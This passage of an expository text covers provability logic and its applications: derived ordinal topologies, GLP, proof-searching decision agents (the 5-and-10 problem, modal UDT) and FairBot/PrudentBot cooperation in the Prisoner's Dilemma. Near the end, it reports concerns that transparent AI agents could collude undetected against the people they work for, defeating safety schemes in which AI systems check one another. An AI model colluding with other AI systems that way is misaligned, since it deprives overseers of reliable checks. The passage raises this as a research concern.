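Golshani (2026), in *Completeness of the Gödel–Löb Provability Logic for Finite Derived Ordinal Topologies*, proved that GL can be the logic of all these topologies at once. The theorem has two hypotheses:

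- the generalised continuum hypothesis, that 2^λ = λ⁺ for every infinite cardinal λ;
- the existence of a measurable cardinal κ with a coherent sequence of normal measures that assigns at least κ measures to κ itself. (A normal measure sorts the subsets of κ into large and small ones.)

Under these hypotheses, Golshani uses forcing, a method for enlarging a universe of sets, to obtain a universe in which the logic of κ is GL under the nth derived topology for every finite n, starting with the interval topology. The construction controls where stationary sets reflect, so that their pattern of reflection can copy any finite tree. This consistency result answers a question open since Blass's work, but it does not show that GL is the logic of these topologies in every universe of sets.

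Anyone comparing these papers should check which topology a number refers to.

| Topology | First limit point | Beklemishev and Gabelaia | Golshani | Aguilera and Fernández-Duque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | τ₀ | – | I₀ |
| interval | ω | τ₁ | τ₀ | I₁ |
| club | ω₁ | τ₂ | τ₁ | τ_c |
| Mahlo | first doubly reflecting cardinal, if any | τ₃ | τ₂ | – |

Aguilera and Fernández-Duque's I₂ belongs to a family of topologies that Thomas Icard introduced. Unlike the club topology, these add only open sets defined from ranks, so they avoid the set-theoretic difficulties. ZFC proves that GL with countably many variables is strongly complete for I₂ on every ordinal above ω^(ω^ω).

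### GLP: several provability operators

Derived topologies also interpret GLP, a logic with infinitely many boxes, [0], [1], [2] and so on, which Giorgi Japaridze introduced in 1986. In one arithmetical reading, [0]A means that PA proves A, and [1]A means that PA proves A if it may also use any true sentence of the form "for every x, B(x)", where B is mechanically checkable. Each further box allows true sentences with one more alternation of quantifiers. As before, ⟨n⟩A abbreviates ¬[n]¬A.

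GLP has the axioms and rules of GL for each operator and two more axioms for m < n:

- [m]A → [n]A. Whatever is provable with less help is provable with more.
- ⟨m⟩A → [n]⟨m⟩A. If A is consistent at level m, then level n proves this.

The second axiom shows a sharp difference between the levels. If PA is consistent, it does not prove that any sentence is consistent with PA. But the statement that A is consistent with PA has the form "no number codes a proof of ¬A", so if it is true, it is one of the extra sentences that [1] allows.

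GLP is not the logic of any class of relational frames, and the argument needs only the operators [0] and [1]. Let the relations R₀ and R₁ interpret these operators on a frame that validates the axioms.

1. By the first new axiom, xR₁z implies xR₀z.
2. By the second, if xR₀y and xR₁z, then zR₀y.
3. Suppose xR₁z. Then xR₀z by step 1, and taking y = z in step 2 gives zR₀z.
4. But R₀ validates Löb's axiom, so no world can see itself.

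So R₁ must be empty, and every such frame validates [1]⊥. This formula, which GLP does not prove, means that PA becomes inconsistent when we add true sentences to it.

Spaces avoid this collapse. A GLP-space has scattered topologies τ₀, τ₁, τ₂, …, each containing the one before, such that every derived set in one topology is open in the next. The second new axiom means that if x is a limit point of A in τₘ, some neighbourhood of x in τₙ contains only limit points of A. This neighbourhood may depend on A, whereas on a frame the same world z must work for every A. For example, if [0] uses the interval topology and [1] the club topology, and A has members arbitrarily close to ω₁, then the limit points of A below ω₁ form a club in ω₁.

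Beklemishev proved that, under the square principles in Blass's theorem, the logic of these two topologies on suitable ordinals is exactly the part of GLP with two operators. In Golshani's universe, the same holds for the third and fourth topologies in the sequence that begins with the interval topology, the fifth and sixth, and so on. Interpreting three operators on the ordinals already requires the Mahlo topology, and hence a large cardinal.

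*Topological completeness of the provability logic GLP* (Beklemishev and Gabelaia, 2013) proves in ZFC alone that GLP is complete for the class of all GLP-spaces. Before that, nobody knew whether ZFC proves that there is a GLP-space in which none of the topologies is discrete. The construction enlarges a scattered topology as far as possible, subject to conditions that include leaving every point's rank unchanged, and then takes the derived topology. The added open sets remove many derived sets that would otherwise isolate points at the next step, so the proof can obtain limit points at every level without assuming any large cardinals exist.

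## Agents that prove things about their own actions

A program that chooses an action by looking for proofs can appear in the sentences it tries to prove. Its action then depends on what PA proves about that action. We can write this dependence as a modalized equation and often solve it in GL.

### The choice between 5 and 10 dollars

Let the universe U be a program that runs an agent A and returns the number of dollars A receives. A has U's source code and its own, by the same trick that proves the diagonal lemma. It looks for proofs in PA of sentences of the form "if A takes action a, then U returns u" and takes the action with the highest proved u. A real program would have to stop searching at some point, so to keep the logic simple we give A an oracle that correctly reports whether PA proves a given sentence.

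Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, study the easiest decision imaginable. A can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, and U returns the value of the bill it takes. Their agent looks for a proof of some sentence

(A takes 5 → U returns x) ∧ (A takes 10 → U returns y)

in which x is greater than y, where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If PA proves such a sentence, A takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10. One would expect it to take 10, but it takes 5.

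Let φ be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0: "if A takes 5, U returns 5, and if A takes 10, U returns 0".

1. PA ⊢ □φ → A takes 5, by inspection of A's source code.
2. PA ⊢ A takes 5 → U returns 5, by inspection of U's.
3. PA ⊢ A takes 5 → (A takes 10 → U returns 0), because A takes only one bill, so the condition "A takes 10" is false.
4. PA ⊢ □φ → φ, from lines 1 to 3.
5. PA ⊢ φ, by Löb's theorem.

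So the oracle reports that φ is provable, and A takes 5. Demski and Garrabrant call a proof of this kind spurious. The proof contains no mistake, and φ is true, but the second half of φ is true only because A does not take 10.

The fixed-point theorem gives the same answer faster. Let p be "A takes 5". PA proves that U never returns 0, so φ is equivalent to p. The other two sentences with x greater than y have x = 10, and PA refutes both. A therefore takes 5 exactly when PA proves p, which gives p ↔ □p. So p is a Henkin sentence, and PA proves p.

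### What the argument needs

As Demski and Garrabrant admit, their agent treats the two actions differently, because a proof can make it take 5 but never 10. A fairer agent treats them alike. For each action, it tests the possible utilities in a fixed order and keeps the first one that PA proves the action yields. It then takes the action with the higher utility, or 10 if they tie.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out what agents of this type do. For each action, the agent keeps either the true utility or the first one on its list. If PA proves a false utility for an action, it also proves the true one, and therefore proves that the agent does not take that action. PA then proves every utility for the action, so the agent keeps the first one it tests. Each search order therefore gives an equation for p.

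| First utility tested for 5 | First utility tested for 10 | Equation | A takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | p ↔ □p | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | p ↔ (□p ∧ ¬□¬p) | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | p ↔ ⊥ | 10 |

Changing one test, as in the second row, prevents the agent's failure. In that row, p is false at height 0, where □¬p is true. This makes □p false at every greater height, so p is false there too.

The failure therefore occurs only if the search follows a particular order that PA can verify. Benson-Tilsen marks the steps that go from "a proof exists" to "A finds this proof". If these steps were always available, the same reasoning would also prove that A takes 10, and PA would be inconsistent. The argument also assumes that A acts on whatever it finds.

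A spurious proof can lead an agent to choose the worse action even when the proof searcher is not faulty. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), has a separate program search only for a proof favouring the worse action. The agent checks that the proof is valid before acting on it, but the check does not protect the agent, because a valid proof exists by the same use of Löb's theorem. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger of spurious proofs.

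An agent that looks for short proofs first takes the 10 dollars, since the genuine proofs are very short here. But if we add a long computation to the branch of U that pays 10, the genuine proof gets longer, while the spurious one doesn't have to cover that branch and can stay about as short as before. A preference for short proofs can then cause the failure even if nobody intended it.

### Taking any action that PA rules out

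Slepnev published the standard repair in 2011, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent works in three steps:

1. If PA proves that A does not take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a utility u such that PA proves "if A takes this action, U returns u".
3. Take the action with the highest u.

Vladimir Nesov devised the first step, which is called "playing chicken with the universe". Its condition is never met, because if PA proved that A does not take some action, the step would make A take such an action, and PA would have proved something false.

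Spurious proofs disappear as a result. From U's source code, PA proves that A gets 10 if it takes 10. If PA also proved that A gets 0 if it takes 10, it would prove that A does not take 10, which it cannot do. So PA proves exactly one utility for each action, the correct one, and A takes 10. Slepnev's own example was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind a second box containing 1,000 dollars. The universe program runs A once to make the prediction and once to find out what A does. PA can therefore prove that taking one box yields 1,000,000 dollars and taking both yields 1,000, so A takes one box.

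The theory A uses must be sound, not just consistent. Suppose A uses PA + □⊥, which is consistent but proves that it proves everything. The theory therefore proves that step 1 makes A take the first action on its list, and so that A does not take the second. It does not prove that A avoids the first action, because the theory would then be inconsistent. So step 1 makes A take the second action, however bad it is.

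Benson-Tilsen objects that this repair makes the agent deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself, and that an agent able to edit its own code might delete the rule. The rule also has no straightforward counterpart for agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious candidate is to take any action that has probability 0, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this may raise the probability only to an infinitesimal value.

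Testing 0 first for both actions happened to succeed, but if we swap the payoffs and keep the tie-breaking rule, the agent gets 5 dollars. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for the class of agents in the table, the only search order that guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs begins, for every action, with the highest possible utility or with a fictitious utility above all the real ones. The fictitious utility has the same effect as step 1. If PA proved that A avoids an action, it would also prove that this action yields the fictitious utility, and A would take an action with such a proof.

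### Modal UDT

A spurious proof does harm by making a good action look bad. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* avoids this without step 1 by having A search for proofs that U returns *at least* u if A takes a given action. A then takes the action with the highest proved lower bound. If the theory is sound, the bound holds for the action A actually takes, so A gets at least that much utility.

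Modal UDT adapts updateless decision theory (UDT) to GL. UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells an agent to choose the policy with the best expected result, supposing that its own algorithm follows that policy. Modal UDT uses provability instead of expectation. Its agent, A, goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, through the actions in a fixed order. A takes the first action for which Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if A takes this action, this outcome results". If PA proves no such sentence, A takes a default action.

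In the choice between the two bills, let q be "A takes 10", which is equivalent to "A gets 10 dollars". Suppose 5 comes first in the order of actions. The first test is whether PA proves ¬q → q, which is equivalent to q. If it does, A takes 5. The second test is whether PA proves q → q, which it does, so in every other case A takes 10. The equation is

q ↔ ¬□q.

The statement that this agent takes 10 is a Gödel sentence, whereas the agent that failed corresponded to a Henkin sentence. The solution is ¬□⊥, which says that PA is consistent. A therefore takes 10, because PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove that A will take 10. The search order already includes the rule of playing chicken, since A would take 5 if PA proved that A wouldn't take 5.

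If 10 comes first, the first test succeeds and q is equivalent to ⊤. PA then proves that A takes 10, so it also proves the spurious but harmless sentence "if A takes 5, it gets 10 dollars". *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (cousin_it, 2017) introduced modal UDT. In a comment on that post, Fallenstein observed that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious proofs.

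Larger problems work the same way, with one formula for each action and each outcome. Actions can appear anywhere in the universe's formulas, because U can run A. Outcomes appear only inside boxes in the agent's formulas, because A cannot run the universe that contains it and has to reason about it instead. Substituting one set of formulas into the other gives a system of modalized equations. Its solutions are letterless, so a computer can evaluate them height by height, and the values that persist at all large heights describe what A does.

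### When modal UDT finds the best action

A decision problem is *provably extensional* if GL proves that the outcome depends only on the action taken. With two actions and two outcomes, let P(p) mean that an agent gets the good outcome, where p means that it takes the first action. The condition is then

GL ⊢ (p ↔ q) → (P(p) ↔ P(q)).

This holds, for instance, whenever p occurs in P(p) only outside boxes. What happens in such a universe can depend on the agent's action, but not on what PA can prove about that action.

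For every provably extensional problem, there is an n such that modal UDT gets the best outcome that any action yields, provided it searches for proofs in PA+n. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* establishes a more general comparison with any other modal decision theory, and a comment there reduces the extra axioms to a single statement of consistency. The argument is short:

1. For each action, there is a true letterless formula that gives the outcome for an agent that simply takes it. Some PA+n proves all these formulas.
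2. Because the problem is provably extensional, PA+n also proves that A would get the same outcome by taking the same action.
3. So A's search stops, at the latest, when it reaches the best of these outcomes.
4. If it stops earlier, PA+n has proved that some action leads to an outcome at least as good. A takes that action, and since PA+n is sound, A gets that outcome.

PA alone is not always enough. Suppose action 1 gives the good outcome if PA is consistent, and action 2 gives it if PA is inconsistent. If A uses PA and tests action 1 first, it takes action 1 at height 0, action 2 at height 1, action 1 at height 2, and action 2 at every height from 3 up. So A actually takes action 2 and gets the bad outcome. With PA+1, A proves that action 1 gives the good outcome and takes it.

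No single n lets modal UDT win every provably extensional problem. For any modal agent, one can write a universe that computes what that agent does in it and gives the best outcome only to agents that act differently. This problem is provably extensional because the outcome depends only on whether the player's action matches a fixed formula. The targeted agent always loses, but modal UDT with a large enough n wins.

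The theorem also fails if the reward depends on what PA proves about the agent. Suppose agent A is rewarded in one universe if PA proves that A takes action 1, and in a second universe if PA proves that A takes action 2. No modal agent is rewarded in both. Every boxed formula is true at height 0, so at that height the agent takes the same action in both universes. PA therefore cannot prove both that it takes action 1 in the first universe and that it takes action 2 in the second. Yet an agent that always takes action 1 is rewarded in the first universe, and one that always takes action 2 is rewarded in the second.

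### Is the conditional to blame?

The problem seems to come from the conditional. "If A takes 10, U returns 0" is a material conditional, so it is true whenever A does not take 10. Benson-Tilsen argues that when PA proves that A avoids an action, the conditionals about that action are true by accident, not because of any relation between U and the agents that take it. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent needs *counterlogicals*, a way to reason about what would follow if a logically false statement were true, and that this requirement rules out most existing accounts of counterfactuals.

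One could instead look for proofs about all programs, such as "any program that takes 10 gets 10 dollars". This evaluates every action correctly when the payoff depends only on the action. Benson-Tilsen mentions this idea but sets it aside because the aim was to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction. The material conditional handles copies easily. If PA proves that another program gives the same output as A, then PA can derive from "A takes this action" that the other program takes it too, and can use this to derive the action's consequences.

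The opposing view, from a comment on *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, is that counterfactuals are about what the agent will prove. The optimality theorem supports this view. Modal UDT uses the same material conditionals as the agent that takes 5 dollars, yet it takes the best action on provably extensional problems if its theory is strong enough. The conditionals alone therefore cannot explain why the other agent takes the 5 dollars.

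But modal UDT does go wrong on other problems. *Third-person counterfactuals* proposes that an action leads to an outcome if PA proves that the action implies the outcome and does not prove that the agent avoids the action. The second condition excludes implications that are provable only because PA rules the action out. Suppose action 2 always gives agent A a middling outcome, and action 1 gives the best outcome unless PA proves that A does not take it, in which case it gives the worst. Evaluating modal UDT height by height, with action 1 tested first, shows that the sentence r, "A takes action 1", is true only at height 0. So r is equivalent to □⊥, and A takes action 2.

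At height 0, every boxed formula is true, including □¬r, so PA proves that action 1 would bring the worst outcome. PA does not prove ¬r, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. By the proposed criterion, action 1 therefore leads to the worst outcome, but an agent that simply took action 1 would get the best one. The proofs are valid and PA does not rule out the action, but A takes it only if PA is inconsistent.

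The difficulty remains if an agent uses conditional probabilities instead of proofs. If the agent is certain it will not take an action, conditioning on that action requires dividing 0 by 0. Making the agent slightly uncertain avoids this, but *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out that the conditional probabilities may still contain spurious correlations, which reflect what could actually cause the agent to take the action. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects turning right to go badly because it would then be malfunctioning, so it keeps turning left.

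They also consider forcing the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict. This gives it real evidence about every action, but only about what happens when it takes the action unpredictably. A security guard who steals once, at random, may go unpunished, but an employer who can read the guard's source code would never hire one who steals as a matter of policy. In this example, as in the cosmic-ray example and the problem with the middling outcome, the agent judges an action by the circumstances in which it would take it, and those differ from its actual circumstances. The security-guard and cosmic-ray examples involve no material conditional or proof.

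## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

A program that can read another program's code can look for proofs about the other's action as well as its own. The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs, with player 1's first:

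| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. If the players meet only once and choose independently, each therefore does best by defecting, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

### Program equilibrium

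Now suppose each player submits a program instead of an action. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium*, a term due to Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), if neither player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own program.

Two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium, but there are also cooperative equilibria. CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Two copies of CliqueBot form such an equilibrium, because they cooperate and get 3 each, while a player who submits any other program against CliqueBot faces defection and gets at most 1. R. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) had already described programs of this kind.

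This form of cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code makes the programs defect. LaVictoire and colleagues note that Howard's version was in BASIC and McAfee's was a formula of recursion theory, so even those two would defect against each other. A list of approved opponents helps only if the programmers anticipated one another.

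A program could instead run its opponent and copy the result. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither finishes.

### FairBot

FairBot cooperates with an opponent X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. As in the last section, we assume an oracle that correctly reports whether PA proves a sentence.

FairBot is *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with it, and PA is sound. An opponent of an unexploitable program can get at most 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, so any two unexploitable programs that cooperate with each other form a program equilibrium.

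Suppose two versions of FairBot, FB₁ and FB₂, written in different programming languages, play each other. Let A be "FB₁ cooperates with FB₂" and B be "FB₂ cooperates with FB₁".

1. PA ⊢ □A → B and PA ⊢ □B → A, by inspection of the two programs.
2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of a conjunction gives proofs of both parts.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
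5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

So both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Slepnev. The proof does not compare the programs' code, and it works for any pair that satisfies line 1. The two programs can even search for proofs in theories that contradict each other, such as PA+1 and PA + □⊥. Line 1 still holds because each theory proves everything that PA proves.

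### Why they do not both defect

Mutual defection looks just as consistent. If PA proved neither A nor B, both programs would defect and A and B would be false, which fits with PA not proving them. There also seems to be an infinite regress, since FB₁ needs a proof about FB₂ before it cooperates, and FB₂ needs a proof about FB₁. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report presenting about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty with a version that limits proof length. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% predicted defection.

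But whether PA proves A is a mathematical fact, and the five lines above show that it does. The code also treats the two actions differently. A program cooperates when it finds a proof of cooperation, as Löb's theorem requires. It defects only when its search fails, so a proof of defection has no effect.

Critch and colleagues also consider a program that defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Two such programs defect against each other, by the same argument with "defects" in place of "cooperates", even though the program seems more generous than FairBot because it cooperates by default.

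GL also tells us what happens when FairBot meets this mirror image of itself. Let p be "FairBot cooperates" and r be "the mirror image defects". Then

p ↔ □¬r, r ↔ □¬p.

Both sentences are true at height 0, where every boxed formula is true, and false at every greater height. So FairBot defects and its mirror image cooperates. The outcome of this match with limited searches was an open problem until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) that it is the same.

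### PrudentBot

Let CooperateBot be the program that always cooperates and DefectBot the one that always defects. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, though it could safely have defected and got 4.

Barasz and colleagues answer the possible objection that this is decency rather than a mistake by saying that it is too tempting to think of programs as people. They give a deliberately silly example in which someone with a cold would rather stay at home than infect friends. The virus could have mutated and put its host in hospital, where it would have had a small chance of causing an outbreak, but it did not. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to go out and spread it in return. They add that the case would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

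Their alternative is PrudentBot, which cooperates with X if X passes two tests:

- *Cooperation test:* PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- *DefectBot test:* PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The cooperation test makes PrudentBot unexploitable. The DefectBot test excludes opponents that cooperate with everyone.

The DefectBot test needs PA+1 to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly when PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA refutes that sentence, so it can prove it only if PA is inconsistent. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to ¬□⊥, which PA+1 proves and PA does not. If the test used PA, PrudentBot would defect against FairBot and against copies of itself.

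With PA+1, FairBot passes the DefectBot test, and PA can prove that it does. Only the cooperation test remains, so PrudentBot and FairBot satisfy line 1 of the earlier proof and cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason, since PrudentBot also cooperates with DefectBot only if PA is inconsistent.

Using a stronger theory in the DefectBot test would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it exploitable. The forum discussion *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program that cooperates with X if PA proves that *PA proves* that X cooperates with it. This program is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copies. But it defects against DefectBot only if □□⊥ is false, that is, only if PA+1 is consistent. PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot defects against this program. A PrudentBot that used PA+2 for the DefectBot test would cooperate.

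FairBot can also cooperate with programs that work by simulation. Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. The random chance of cooperating without simulating eventually ends any chain of simulations. Suppose ε-grounded FairBot plays against the proof-based FairBot, and let E be "ε-grounded FairBot cooperates" and F be "the proof-based FairBot cooperates". PA proves □E → F from the proof-based FairBot's code and F → E from ε-grounded FairBot's code. It therefore proves □E → E and, by Löb's theorem, E, so both cooperate.

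But PrudentBot defects against the simulator because the simulator occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld fixes this by requiring only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with high enough probability.

### Modal agents

Write [X(Y)] for "X cooperates with Y", and abbreviate the programs' names to FB, PB, CB and DB. FairBot and PrudentBot then follow these rules for every opponent X:

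- [FB(X)] ↔ □[X(FB)]
- [PB(X)] ↔ □[X(PB)] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬[X(DB)])

Barasz and colleagues call an agent a *modal agent of rank 0* if a modal formula φ(p) determines its choice, where p means "my opponent cooperates with me" and occurs only inside boxes. The formula for an agent of higher rank may also mention, again only inside boxes, what the opponent does against particular modal agents of lower rank. FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot have rank 0, and PrudentBot has rank 1 because its formula mentions what the opponent does against DefectBot.

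As with fixed points in general, the boxes ensure that every match has exactly one outcome.

One could also let an agent look for proofs about its own action. Critch and colleagues define a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", which seems easier to prove than FairBot's condition. If p is "I cooperate" and q is "my opponent cooperates", the equation is

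p ↔ □(p → q).

Its solution is □q, because substituting □q for p gives □q ↔ □(□q → q), which is Löb's axiom together with its trivial converse. So with unlimited search, this program is FairBot. Barasz and colleagues use the fixed-point theorem to remove references to an agent's own action from any such rule.

GL settles a match between two modal agents X and Y as follows:

1. Settle every match between X and a third party that Y's formula mentions, and between Y and a third party that X's formula mentions. These matches involve agents of lower rank, so the process ends.
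2. Put the resulting letterless formulas into the formulas for X and Y. This leaves two equations, for [X(Y)] and [Y(X)], in which both unknowns occur only inside boxes.
3. Solve the equations, or evaluate them height by height, as for modal UDT.

LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that carries out this calculation. According to Duclaux and colleagues, A. M. Berns formalised the theory of modal agents in Lean in 2026.

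Since solutions are unique, the outcome depends only on the two agents' formulas, not on how their code is written. More generally, if PA proves that two programs act alike against every opponent, every modal agent treats them alike. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it can treat such programs differently. Suppose a second program, with different code, cooperates only with the original CliqueBot. The two programs act alike against every opponent, but CliqueBot cooperates with its own copy and defects against the second program.

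### The matches by height

CooperateBot and DefectBot each act the same way at every height. In the table for the other two agents, C means "cooperates" and D means "defects". The last column gives the first theory that proves what the agent actually does.

| Agent and opponent | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 and up | "It cooperates" is equivalent to | Provable in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot or PrudentBot | C | C | C | ⊤ | PA |
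| FairBot against CooperateBot | C | C | C | ⊤ | PA |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | □⊥ | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot against FairBot or PrudentBot | C | C | C | ⊤ | PA |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | □⊥ | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | □□⊥ | PA+2 |

At height 0, every search for a proof succeeds, so both agents cooperate with everyone, as they would if PA were inconsistent.

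The last row takes one more step than the others. CooperateBot passes the cooperation test at every height. It passes the DefectBot test only if PA+1 proves that CooperateBot defects. CooperateBot never defects, so PA+1 could prove this only if it were inconsistent. "PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot" is therefore equivalent to □□⊥. This formula is false, so PrudentBot defects, but proving that it defects requires the consistency of PA+1, which is an axiom of PA+2.

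The actual outcomes give the agent in each row these payoffs:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

No agent here does better than PrudentBot against any of the four opponents. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* adds that FairBot paired with PrudentBot is a strong Nash equilibrium, so the two players could not both do better even by changing programs together. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no such equilibrium.

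### Why PrudentBot has to ask about a third party

No rank-0 agent can do the same job as the agent that uses the DefectBot test. Barasz and colleagues proved that any rank-0 agent that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot.

Let X be a rank-0 agent with formula φ, and suppose that X and FairBot cooperate.

1. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves [X(FB)], so PA proves [X(FB)].
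2. PA therefore proves □[X(FB)], which is equivalent to [FB(X)]. So PA proves that FairBot cooperates with X.
3. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. So [X(FB)] and [X(CB)] are both equivalent to φ(⊤).
4. Since PA proves [X(FB)], it proves [X(CB)].

X can check only whether its opponent cooperates with it, and both FairBot and CooperateBot do. They differ only in how they treat other programs.

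### Three obstacles to a best agent

PrudentBot's success against those four opponents does not make it the best agent overall. No program X can do best against every possible program, because some program cooperates with every opponent except X. Modal agents cannot single out an opponent by its code, but Barasz and colleagues found three other obstacles that apply to them.

*Opponents can punish good play.* If two modal agents act differently against some modal opponent, then some modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. For example, TrollBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot therefore scores 3 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot score 1.

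*Some weaknesses do not show up against modal opponents.* JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. It takes the same action as FairBot against every opponent, so every modal agent treats the two alike and none can exploit JustBot. But a program that recognises FairBot's exact code, cooperates with it and defects against everyone else gets a payoff of 4 against JustBot. A standard based only on modal opponents would rate JustBot as highly as FairBot.

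*Some opponents are too slow.* For each number K, WaitFairBot_K cooperates with X if PA+K is consistent and proves that X cooperates with it. Every PA+K is in fact consistent, but requiring this makes WaitFairBot_K defect at all heights up to K. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent X that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough. They only sketch the proof, but it is short if we work by height:

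1. X defects against DefectBot at every height from some n up. Take K to be at least n.
2. X's action at height K depends only on what its opponent does at lower heights. There WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone, just like DefectBot. So X defects against WaitFairBot_K at height K.
3. At any height above K, WaitFairBot_K cooperates only if X cooperates at every lower height from K up. X defects at height K, so WaitFairBot_K never cooperates.

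Using a stronger theory solves the problem only in some cases. FairBot fails to cooperate with WaitFairBot₀, and a version of FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 succeeds, but every version fails against WaitFairBot_K for some larger K. Similarly, no single PA+n was enough for modal UDT to solve every problem.

Barasz and colleagues still consider PrudentBot good enough for the modal agents it is likely to meet. They expect some agents to ignore predictions of others' behaviour and some to respond to them, but they don't expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally. That is plausible for TrollBot, which rewards cooperation with a program that always defects. But it is a judgement about which opponents exist, and they leave open whether anyone can turn it into a formal standard.

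### From modal agents to real ones

These results depend on three strong assumptions.

The theory in which an agent searches for proofs must be sound. A FairBot that uses PA + □⊥ cooperates with ordinary FairBots, but it can be exploited. One opponent that exploits it cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. This opponent always defects, yet PA + □⊥ proves that it cooperates, so this FairBot cooperates and gets 0.

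The agents also need unlimited search, so we gave them an oracle. Barasz and colleagues use versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length to extend their results to programs that always finish.

Finally, each agent must receive the other's actual code. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that get only partial information about their opponents. Suppose that, for any program a player submits and anything that program learns about its opponent, the player could switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player wants. If this holds for both players, mutual defection is the only outcome of a program equilibrium without randomisation, as in the ordinary game.

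They also simulated populations of eight programs, including a FairBot with limited search. Each program received a probability distribution over its possible opponents and cooperated if enough of the probability fell on programs it would cooperate with. In simulations where the required share was 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. When the required share was 100%, cooperation needed full transparency.

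Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The theorems show that such cooperation is possible, not that it is practical. Barasz and colleagues see only the slightest analogy between programs reading each other's code and people reading one another. They consider governments and corporations a closer match, but do not think the results apply straightforwardly even there.

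Other games raise problems that FairBot does not solve. If a game has several good outcomes, agents modelled on FairBot or PrudentBot still have to settle on one of them, which is a coordination or bargaining problem. Barasz and colleagues find it hard to imagine how three players who must divide a prize by majority vote could reach an agreement by reading one another's code.

Software comes closest to meeting the assumption that agents can read each other's code. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests that games between programs are a natural model for interactions between AI agents, since programs can be transparent in a way people cannot. Levine also warns that transparent agents could collude against the people they work for, in ways those people might not detect. Duclaux and colleagues have the same concern about safety methods in which AI systems check one another, since these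 methods fail if the systems cooperate with each other. They suggest that designers control how much the systems can learn about each other.

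## Agents with limited proof search

In GL, □A means that A has a proof, however long, which is why FairBot needed an oracle. A real program has to stop searching at some point. Let □_k A mean "A has a proof of at most k characters", and let FairBot_k cooperate if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates with it, and defect otherwise. FairBot_k always halts, because there are only finitely many strings to check.

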